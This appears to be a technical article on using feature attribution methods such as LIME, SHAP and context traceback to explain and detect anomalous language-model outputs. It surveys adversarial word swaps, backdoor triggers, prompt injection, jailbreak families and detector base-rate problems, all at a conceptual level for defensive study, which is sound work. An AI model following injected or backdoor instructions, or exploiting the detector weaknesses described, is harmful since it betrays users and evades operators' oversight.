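# Feature attribution for explaining and detecting anomalous outputs of language models

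## Anomalous outputs and the two ways of checking them

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a word, a sentence or a whole passage) contributed to it. Security researchers use these scores to find the altered word or planted instruction behind an output that looks wrong, and some have built detectors that use the scores. A different kind of check, ensemble disagreement, runs several models on the same input and treats a difference between their outputs as a warning.

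*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a film review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later includes the phrase "a sick joke". A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into negative and positive, labels it negative. When "worst" is changed to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", the same classifier labels it positive. The replacements are loose synonyms, and "the tough trash" is clumsy English, but no reader would take the new version for praise.

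### Labels, tokens and probabilities

A text classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. For each label it computes a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The original review had a logit of 3.44 for negative and −3.46 for positive, giving a 99.9% probability of negative. After the two swaps, the logits were −1.85 for negative and 2.17 for positive, giving a 98.2% probability of positive. The classifier was almost as confident in the wrong label as it had been in the right one, so a rule that flags only low-confidence outputs would miss this review.

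A generative language model does the same arithmetic over a much longer list, made up of many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a logit for every token, converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A generative model can also classify text if the prompt asks for a label and a program maps the reply to one of the categories.

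### Kinds of anomalous output

An output is anomalous when a competent reader of the input would not expect it from a properly working model. The cause is often a manipulated input, meaning one that somebody changed or wrote to make the model misbehave.

The doctored film review is an example of adversarial text, which is worded slightly differently from the original and means roughly the same thing, but gets the wrong label. The attacker alters individual inputs, not the model, and usually changes as few words as possible. Mosca and colleagues worked mainly with DistilBERT, a small model by today's standards, but later models have the same weakness. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the same definition to large language models used as classifiers, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives examples of successful manipulation of search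 systems, generative models and the reward models that score answers during training.

A backdoor attack begins earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that a particular trigger, such as an odd word or phrase, produces a chosen output regardless of what the rest of the text means. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger can force a classifier to give a particular label or stop a chatbot from refusing requests. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, warns that a backdoor can survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

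Prompt injection affects models that read outside material, such as web pages or email. Someone hides an instruction in that material, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. NIST attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, with nothing to keep them apart. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had put hidden text in their papers asking AI reviewers for a positive review. Such instructions often fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of injected web pages on 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

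In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The prompt gets around the developer's restrictions, and the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. The answer may be fluent, accurate and exactly what the prompt asked for, but it is anomalous only because it breaks the developer's rules. Jailbreaks also vary widely in form. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, including odd strings of characters added to the end of a request, persuasive rewording and translation into Zulu.

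Language models can hallucinate without being attacked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it is uncertain, and blames training and grading schemes that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term first meant text not grounded in the source the model was working from, and later came to cover false statements in general. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the earlier, narrower sense with an article that reports US approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary that says the regulator rejected it. That summary can be checked against the article alone, but checking an answer that came with no source requires outside knowledge.

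### Detecting, locating and explaining

People who investigate anomalous outputs may want to detect that something is wrong with an input or output, locate the part of the input responsible, or explain why the model reacted to that part as it did. Writing on the subject often conflates these three goals.

Mosca and colleagues tested the film review by replacing one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and running the classifier again. Without "tough", the logits moved to 2.14 for negative and −1.50 for positive, and the classifier labelled the review negative again. Blanking out "silly" also restored the right label, but blanking out "absolutely" did not. In the original review, even blanking out "worst" did not change the label. The test locates the two words that the attacker changed, but it does not explain why "tough" pushes the review towards praise. Perhaps people who liked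 a film often called it tough in the training data, but confirming that would require looking at the training data or inside the model.

In practice, too, a method can detect an injected prompt without locating it. A detector for injected prompts typically classifies a whole document. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, considered the obvious way to locate the injection with such a detector, which is to run it on shorter and shorter stretches of text until it flags the smallest one it can. They list several problems with this. The search takes so many runs that the detector's errors accumulate, and the detector was built for whole documents, not fragments. It also reacts mainly to the injected instruction, so it tends to miss any false data the attacker supplied with it.

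Locating the text that caused a bad output helps the operator respond to it. If a hidden instruction sits in one of two hundred product reviews, an operator who knows which one can trace the account that posted it, delete that review and summarise the rest. Wang and colleagues treat locating the text as forensic work that begins after a detector, a fact-checking system or a user has flagged a bad output.

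Feature attribution mainly helps investigators locate the parts of an input that mattered to an output. Its best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, score each part of the input, and the highest scores show where to look first. Detecting an anomaly takes a further step, because even unaltered inputs have a highest-scoring word. Mosca and colleagues therefore trained a second model to distinguish the scores of altered reviews from those of unaltered ones. Attribution only partly explains an output, because other methods are needed to find out why the high-scoring parts mattered.

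Ensemble disagreement can only detect anomalous outputs, not explain them. A high disagreement score means that at least one model has probably gone wrong, but it does not identify any word or passage. Detection also depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models accept the same false claim, comparing them does not reveal the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls this false agreement.

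Whether an anomaly can be traced to a specific part of the input depends on the kind of anomaly. Adversarial text, backdoor triggers and injected instructions can each be traced this way. A jailbreak may be traceable if it relies on an added string of characters, but the effect of a persuasive rewording can depend on the whole prompt. A hallucination may have no cause in the input, and the useful sign is then that no passage of the source contributed much to the answer.

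### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Four numbers then describe how well the alarms work:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector catches.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.
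- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

All four measures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

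A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. Suppose nine in ten harmless inputs score below every attack, and the remaining tenth score above every attack. The AUROC is 0.9, yet the detector cannot catch any attack without also flagging that tenth of harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder cases among real jailbreak detectors, which had a high AUROC on some families of attack but caught few of those attacks at a strict threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside AUROC.

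Precision has a further dependence that is easy to overlook: it changes with how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The detector that Mosca and colleagues built had a recall of 94.2% and an F1 score of 92.1% on a test set in which half the reviews were altered. In a closely related run it wrongly flagged 10.5% of the untouched reviews. Round these to a recall of 94% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 10%, and apply them to two sets of 100,000 inputs:

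| | Half the inputs are attacks | 100 inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 47,000 | 94 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Total alarms | 52,000 | 10,084 |
| Precision | 90.4% | 0.9% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both columns use the same detector and threshold. In the second column, an analyst would have to go through about 107 alarms to find one attack. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be real attacks.

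One attack in a thousand inputs is not an extreme assumption. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injected prompts on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The true rate is at least this high, since they searched for known phrases, and a system that attackers target will meet far more. Attacks are much more common in test sets. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

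Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector with an F1 score above 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 1.3% on ordinary test data. Its precision was 89% when there were nine harmless inputs for each attack, but 7% when there were 999. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of current detectors, the best detector for injections had a recall of 92.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. By the formula, slightly under a quarter of its alarms would be correct if one input in a thousand were an attack.

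The false-alarm rate may be higher in real use than in the laboratory. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of one jailbreak detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was guarding.

An operator may prefer to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms if a missed attack would be disastrous. When Mosca and colleagues lowered their detector's threshold, recall rose from 95.2% to 98.4% and the false-alarm rate rose from 10.5% to 17.7%. With 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, that change would catch about three more attacks and add about 7,200 false alarms.

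## Computing a word-level explanation with LIME and SHAP

To score the words of a text, LIME and SHAP remove some of them, run the model on the rest, and record how the output changes. They repeat this with other selections, then compute one score per word from the recorded changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they explain and how they summarise the changes.

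A two-word review is enough to compare them. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not bad" and its shortened versions these probabilities of being positive:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.80 |

Each word on its own makes the review look worse, but together they make it look good. One number per word cannot represent both the separate and combined effects. Each method leaves out different information, so they produce different scores from the same four probabilities.

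### Choosing the parts and the value function

Whole words are usually better parts than tokens, since a fragment of a word means little to a reader. In a long document, using sentences or passages as the parts reduces the number of runs. LIME's standard program for text treats every occurrence of a word as a single part, so if "good" appears ten times, it removes all ten at once (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). This suits a classifier that only counts words, but it could hide the position of a trigger word that also appears harmlessly elsewhere in the text.

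If the classifier is a prompted language model, the instructions should stay in every version of the input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed Shapley values for models that answer questions about pictures, removing parts of the question and the picture but always keeping the instruction on how to answer. Without that instruction, a model might stop answering yes or no, and the scores would partly measure that change.

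The scores divide up changes in a number called the value function. Probability is the easiest value function to read, but it makes changes near 0 and 1 look small. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds (with two labels, the difference between their logits) by 2.3, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers them by only 0.4. Log-odds are therefore the better choice when the classifier is very confident, as it was about the doctored film review.

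With a prompted model, the program can read the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first output token and rescale them to add up to one, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues did. If the provider returns only text, an operator can ask the model for a numerical score, or run each version of the input several times and use the share of runs that gave the label. With more than two labels, the operator also has to choose which quantity to explain. For a suspicious output, a good choice is the probability of the label the model gave minus the probability of the label a reader would expect.

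### Removing a word

Deletion works with any model and is LIME's default, but it leaves ungrammatical text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on full sentences may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words, so the score mixes the two effects.

Masking replaces a word with a placeholder token, so the other words keep their positions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that this is better than inserting an average or all-zero word vector, because a mask removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That is plausible only for models that were trained with the placeholder. BERT and its relatives were trained to fill in masked words. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also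 saw masks in training, and learned to treat them as missing information. Most chat models had no such training, so a mask is just an unfamiliar string in their input.

Attention masking needs no placeholder, because the word stays in the text and the program blocks the rest of the model from using it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested six ways of removing a picture. They reasoned that a good method should reproduce the answers the model gives with no picture. Attention masking came closest, with a divergence of 0.37 against 1.38 to 3.27 for the others. The test used 100 questions and removed pictures, not words, so it is only indirect evidence for text. The method also requires control over how the model runs, which commercial interfaces rarely offer.

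The last option is to replace the word with another that fits. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over the words likely to fill the gap, given the rest of the text, because only this is consistent with the basic rules of probability. LIME-LLM similarly uses a language model to fill the gaps, leaving all other words unchanged. Half of the fillings are meant to keep the original label and half to change it, so they are not a fair sample of likely words.

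Mihaila and colleagues tested the idea on 150 texts by checking whether high scores fell on the words that human annotators had marked as important. On film reviews their method had an AUROC of 0.681, 34% above ordinary LIME. That puts LIME at about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The result shows how much broken text may degrade LIME's scores. However, annotators mark the words that matter to people, and a classifier may use others. The test also included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas an investigator of anomalous outputs mostly cares about the ones it got wrong.

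Replacement also suits doctored text because putting a likely word in place of "tough" nearly undoes the attacker's swap. Deletion is still the first step that takes the least compute. If a word's score changes sign when the program masks the word instead of deleting it, the score reflects the removal method more than the word.

### How many versions to run

Leave-one-out scoring needs the fewest runs, one for the full text and one with each word removed. A word's score is the value for the full text minus the value without that word. For "not" that is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and for "bad" it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) used this kind of erasure on words and on the internal units of neural networks.

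An operator can see from these scores exactly how the probability changes when one word is removed. But the scores add up to 1.10, while the probability for the whole review differs by only 0.30 from its value with no words. The combination of two words makes the review positive, and leave-one-out credits the full effect to each of them.

Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing just one may barely change the model's output, so both score near zero. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) saw this with decision trees in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. A procedure that removed one word at a time missed many of the words the trees relied on, because removing a single word often had no effect.

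Running every combination of words avoids both problems, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a million for twenty. An operator with ten passages to score might run all 1,024 combinations. For longer inputs, programs draw a random sample of combinations, usually 5,000 for LIME. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), larger samples made LIME's explanations more faithful to the classifier, but computing time rose steeply.

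### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here, the players are the words. If the words are added to an empty text one at a time, each changes the value function's output by an amount that depends on which words are already there. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.40, and "bad" then raises it by 0.40. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.40, and "not" then raises it by 0.70. Each word's average change is (−0.10 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.30 for "not" and (0.40 − 0.40) / 2 = 0 for "bad". These add up to 0.30, the difference between the probability with both words (0.80) and with neither (0.50).

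The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. If N is the set of all n words and v(S) is the value function when only the words in S remain, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

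"Bad" has a Shapley value of zero, even though removing it halves the probability from 0.80 to 0.40. On its own, "bad" lowers the probability by 0.40, and "not" lowers it by 0.10. If these effects simply added up, the probability for "not bad" would be 0.00. It is 0.80, so combining the words adds 0.80. The Shapley value splits this equally between them, so "bad" gets −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 and "not" gets −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30. Leave-one-out gives each word the whole 0.80, so "bad" gets 0.40 and "not" gets 0.70.

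An even split may look arbitrary, but it follows from four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value with all the words minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never makes a difference scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

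Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a two-word example in which the scores add up to twice the total. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a slightly different set of axioms. The key one is consistency, which requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other words are present.

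The axioms determine how to divide the total among the words, but the total itself depends on the value function. With log-odds as the value function, the Shapley values for "not bad" are 1.59 and −0.20, so "bad" now counts slightly against the positive label. The scores also depend on the classifier's output for the empty text. With probability as the value function, raising that output from 0.50 to 0.60 would make the scores 0.25 and −0.05. The leave-one-out scores would not change, since they don't use the empty text.

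### LIME's local linear fit

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a surrogate model, a weighted sum of the words present, to the large model's outputs on versions of one text. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]².

Here f is the large model's probability for the label, z is a perturbation of the original text x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words z keeps. The term L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by a locality weight πₓ(z) that is larger for versions closer to the original. This weight equals exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a sparsity penalty that allows at most K words to have non-zero weights,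 so that a person can understand the result.

The program proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random number of words to remove, then choose that many words at random and delete them.
2. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability.
3. Repeat, typically 5,000 times, and weight each version by its closeness to the original.
4. Select the K most useful words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero.
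5. Fit the final weights for those words by least squares.

A low K makes the explanation easy to read, but a word outside the top K gets no score, so a high K is better when looking for a planted word.

With equal weights on the four versions of "not bad" and no sparsity limit, the best linear surrogate starts at 0.30, adds 0.30 if "not" is present and adds nothing for "bad". It predicts 0.30, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.60 where the classifier gave 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.80, so it misses every point by 0.20. Its R-squared, the share of the variation it accounts for, is 0.36. The slopes match the Shapley values here, but with more than two words they generally would not. A poor fit is a sign that the words act in combination, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the quality of the fit along with the explanation.

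LIME's locality weights change the scores. With the default settings that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, the full review gets a weight of 1, each one-word version about 0.50, and the empty text about 0.0003. The empty text therefore has almost no effect on a fit to the four versions, and the fit can match the other three almost exactly. Its slopes are 0.70 and 0.40, the same as the leave-one-out scores. The actual program would give different slopes, because it draws versions at random and does not produce the four in equal numbers.

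No principle determines the right width. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the LIME score of the word "came" in one review was negative at a narrow width and positive at a wider one. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* tested five widths, and a measure of faithfulness ranged from 67 to 79 on film reviews but only from 78 to 81 on a set of hateful posts. The random draws also add noise, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME is known to give different explanations on repeated runs, so it is worth running LIME several times to check that the top words stay the same.

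LIME does well in simple cases where the right answer is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words per text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough samples, LIME gives sensible scores for linear models and small decision trees. The procedure works as intended in these cases, but language models are much further from linear.

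### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's gives exact Shapley values if it drops the sparsity penalty and uses a particular set of weights. For a version that keeps s of n words, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both, which makes the scores add up to the total change.

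For "not bad", the surrogate must therefore start at 0.50, and the two scores must add up to 0.30. The two one-word versions have equal weight, so we minimise (φ_not + 0.10)² + (φ_bad + 0.40)² under that condition. The solution is φ_not = 0.30 and φ_bad = 0, as before. The surrogate matches the model on "not bad" and on the empty text, but it is off by 0.40 on each single word.

These weights differ sharply from LIME's. In a ten-word text, KernelSHAP gives a version that keeps one word the same weight as one that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. LIME's default weights favor versions closer to the original text, falling from 0.98 with one word removed to 0.50 with five removed and 0.02 with nine removed. KernelSHAP's estimates therefore depend a good deal on nearly empty texts, where a word's effect stands out but the input is least natural.

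KernelSHAP also has to sample when the input has more than about fifteen words. An older approach averages over a random sample of orders. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the SHAP work, KernelSHAP's regression needed fewer runs than the older approach to reach the same accuracy on the decision trees tested. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used 1,500 runs per input and reduced the noise by pairing each random selection of parts with its opposite, which keeps exactly the parts the first removed.

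### Access and cost

LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out and Partition SHAP need only the model's outputs. Partition SHAP groups neighbouring words into a tree, then divides the score between large groups, between the smaller groups inside them, and so on down to single words. This saves many model runs and keeps phrases together, but the scores depend on the tree and can differ from ordinary Shapley values.

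DeepSHAP needs access to the network's internals. It approximates Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards, layer by layer, to the input. The approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and treats the components as roughly linear, which makes it faster but somewhat less accurate.

Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would move if each input number changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input, such as all-zero word vectors, and move in a straight line to the actual input. The score for input number i is

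(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the output. Adding up the scores for all the numbers in a word's vector gives the word's score. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Integrated gradients requires more than the four probabilities for "not bad". It also uses gradients at points between the inputs, and those points correspond to no actual text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, reject the method for financial text partly for this reason. The objection is weaker for a model trained on masks, because the path can start from a vector the model has learned to treat as a missing word.

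| Method | Access needed | Model runs for n words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | n + 1 |
| LIME | outputs | 5,000 by default |
| Exact Shapley values | outputs | 2ⁿ |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | often 1,000 or more |
| Partition SHAP | outputs | roughly n² at most |
| DeepSHAP | the network's internals | one forward and one backward pass per baseline |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |

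The number of model runs multiplies if the classifier itself combines several models or runs. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) considers defences that classify a text by a vote over 1,000 or more copies, each with some words randomly removed. An explanation that needs 1,000 perturbations then takes at least a million runs. Their method avoids this by computing scores from the votes the defence has already collected.

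For heavy use, training a small network to predict the scores may be worthwhile. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built one that was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, with little loss of accuracy. It takes the large model's internal states as input, and its training data came from 512 runs of the large model per example, so this approach makes sense only for an operator who controls the model and has many inputs to explain.

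### Reading positive and negative scores

A word's score is positive if, by the method's calculation, the word raised the value function, and negative if it lowered it. With two labels, explaining the probability of "negative" instead of "positive" reverses every sign. Scores are in the units of the value function, so the 0.30 for "not" is thirty percentage points, measured from the text with no words.

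A score near zero can mean that the word had no effect or, as with "bad", that it had strong effects that cancelled out. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases here because it gives "bad" a score of 0.40. Computing both scores takes little extra work, and a large gap between them shows that the word affects the output mainly in combination with other words.

People seem to find the Shapley division natural, at least in simple cases. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked 30 people to divide the credit for a score of 2. Their answers agreed much better with the Shapley values, which are 1 for each symptom, than with LIME's. Leave-one-out would give each symptom −3, because removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. That is also correct, but it measures the effect of removing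 one symptom rather than each symptom's share of the credit.

None of these scores describe how the model reached its output. Any method that uses only the model's outputs would give the same scores to a large network and a four-row lookup table if both returned the same four probabilities for "not bad". A score of zero for "bad" therefore does not mean the network ignored the word, and the 0.30 for "not" does not show the network has a rule for negation.

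A word's score measures how much the word moved the output, not the reason it did. Chen and Guo compared two sentences reporting stable earnings, one about Amazon and one about Coca-Cola. The word "earnings" scored 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. They explain the difference by saying that investors prize growth in a technology company and consistency in a mature one. This may be right, but it is based on their knowledge of finance rather than on the scores.

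The scores can still show that a model relies on the wrong evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words with the highest scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

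### Scores for language-model classifiers

Chen and Guo recently applied the same arithmetic to much larger classifiers, using baseline Shapley values, which replace an absent phrase with a neutral one or with nothing. In one example, which has the same form as "not bad", they used BART-Large-MNLI to classify the industry of a company described as "a leading AI lending marketplace". BART-Large-MNLI is a general language model that can sort text into categories without special training. The probability of "technology" was 0.24 without "AI" and "lending", 0.82 with only "AI", 0.05 with only "lending" and 0.56 with both. The Shapley values are 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending".

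Leave-one-out gives nearly the same result, 0.51 and −0.26, because the two words affect this label almost independently. They interact more on "finance", so the methods differ more. The Shapley values for that label are −0.31 and 0.48, while leave-one-out gives −0.49 and 0.30.

The same model mislabeled a description of Voleon, an investment firm that uses machine learning for trading, giving "technology" 64% and "finance" 14%. The scores help explain the error. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50 for technology and −0.20 for finance, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to finance and "trading strategies" only 0.06. Chen and Guo conclude that the model responds too weakly to some financial terms and may need further training on financial text. One example is not enough to establish this, but it gives a developer a specific hypothesis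 to test.

They also prove that baseline Shapley values respect some common-sense rules, such as never giving a negative score to a phrase that raises the output in every context. Leave-one-out satisfies this rule too, and the rule guarantees nothing for a word like "bad", whose effect changes direction with the context.

Sometimes no single word explains a wrong label. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) examined LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a collection of customer questions to banks. Both methods highlighted words closely tied to the label, and errors tended to be between categories that shared many top LIME words. If two categories both depend on "card" and "payment", a high score for "card" does little to explain why the model chose the wrong one. Explaining the difference between the two labels' probabilities should help more, because a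 word that supports both equally then scores zero.

Exact Shapley values are feasible to compute for long documents if the text is divided into larger parts. Chen and Guo asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated everything under one heading as a single part. The 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, has six headings and therefore 64 combinations of parts. GPT-5.2 gave the bank the maximum score of 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for 0.22. Averaging 30 runs kept the margins of error at about a tenth of a point or less.

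The paper treats the bank's collapse as support for these scores, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5.2 was released long after the collapse and may have recognised the bank. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also received a 10. The small margins of error show that the scores are stable from run to run, but they don't measure whether the scores are accurate.

Randomness in the model's answers also affects the sum of the scores. Naudot and colleagues showed that the scores may not add up to the total change if the program asks the model again each time a combination comes up in the formula. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the sum and saves runs. But each stored answer is still a single random draw, so the scores can be just as noisy even when they add up exactly, and measuring that noise requires repeated runs.

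## Tracing a suspicious answer to passages in a long prompt

A generative model may read thousands of words of web pages, documents or earlier messages before it answers. Context traceback means finding the passages that caused a given answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the model had read a joke on Reddit. The removal methods that explain a classifier's label also work here, but the scored parts are usually sentences or passages, and the value function has to measure a whole written answer.

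### Scoring a written answer

The usual value function is the log-probability of the answer the model already gave. If the answer R consists of the tokens r₁ to rₘ, Q is the user's question and S is the set of passages left in the prompt, then

v(S) = log p(R | S, Q) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | S, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to m.

For each perturbation, the program feeds the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer and reads off the probability of each answer token. This takes one pass through the network because the model does not have to write a new answer.

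Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 with the full prompt, and 0.01, 0.70 and 0.95 without one passage. The sum of the natural log probabilities falls from −0.38 to −5.01. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first token, which might be a surname that the passage supplied.

An investigator can also trace a single sentence of the answer by summing over only its tokens, with the earlier part of the answer left in place. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that this can miss the source when the sentence follows from an earlier one. If the answer says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, tracing the second sentence may find no relevant passage, because the model can work out his age from the first sentence, which is still in place.

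When a provider returns text without probabilities, the program can have the model write a new answer for each perturbation and measure how similar it is to the original. TracLLM does this with BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. Generating a full answer for each perturbation takes more computation, and random variation between answers adds noise.

Dividing the prompt into smaller parts locates the source more precisely, but removing one part can change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Using passages of about 100 words reduces this problem, but an injected instruction may then be split across two passages.

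A passage can cause an answer without supporting it. If the model misinterprets a sentence and produces a false statement, nothing in the context supports the statement, but traceback should still identify the misinterpreted sentence. A passage that fully supports the answer can also score near zero if the model learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer without the passage.

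### Random removal and a linear fit

ContextCite adapts LIME to written answers:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Record the probability of the original answer given the sentences that remain.
4. Repeat this 32 times or more, and convert each probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear fit.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso. The weights are the scores.

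Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts all versions equally. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot estimate 98 weights from 32 observations, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. The number of versions it needs grows linearly with the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

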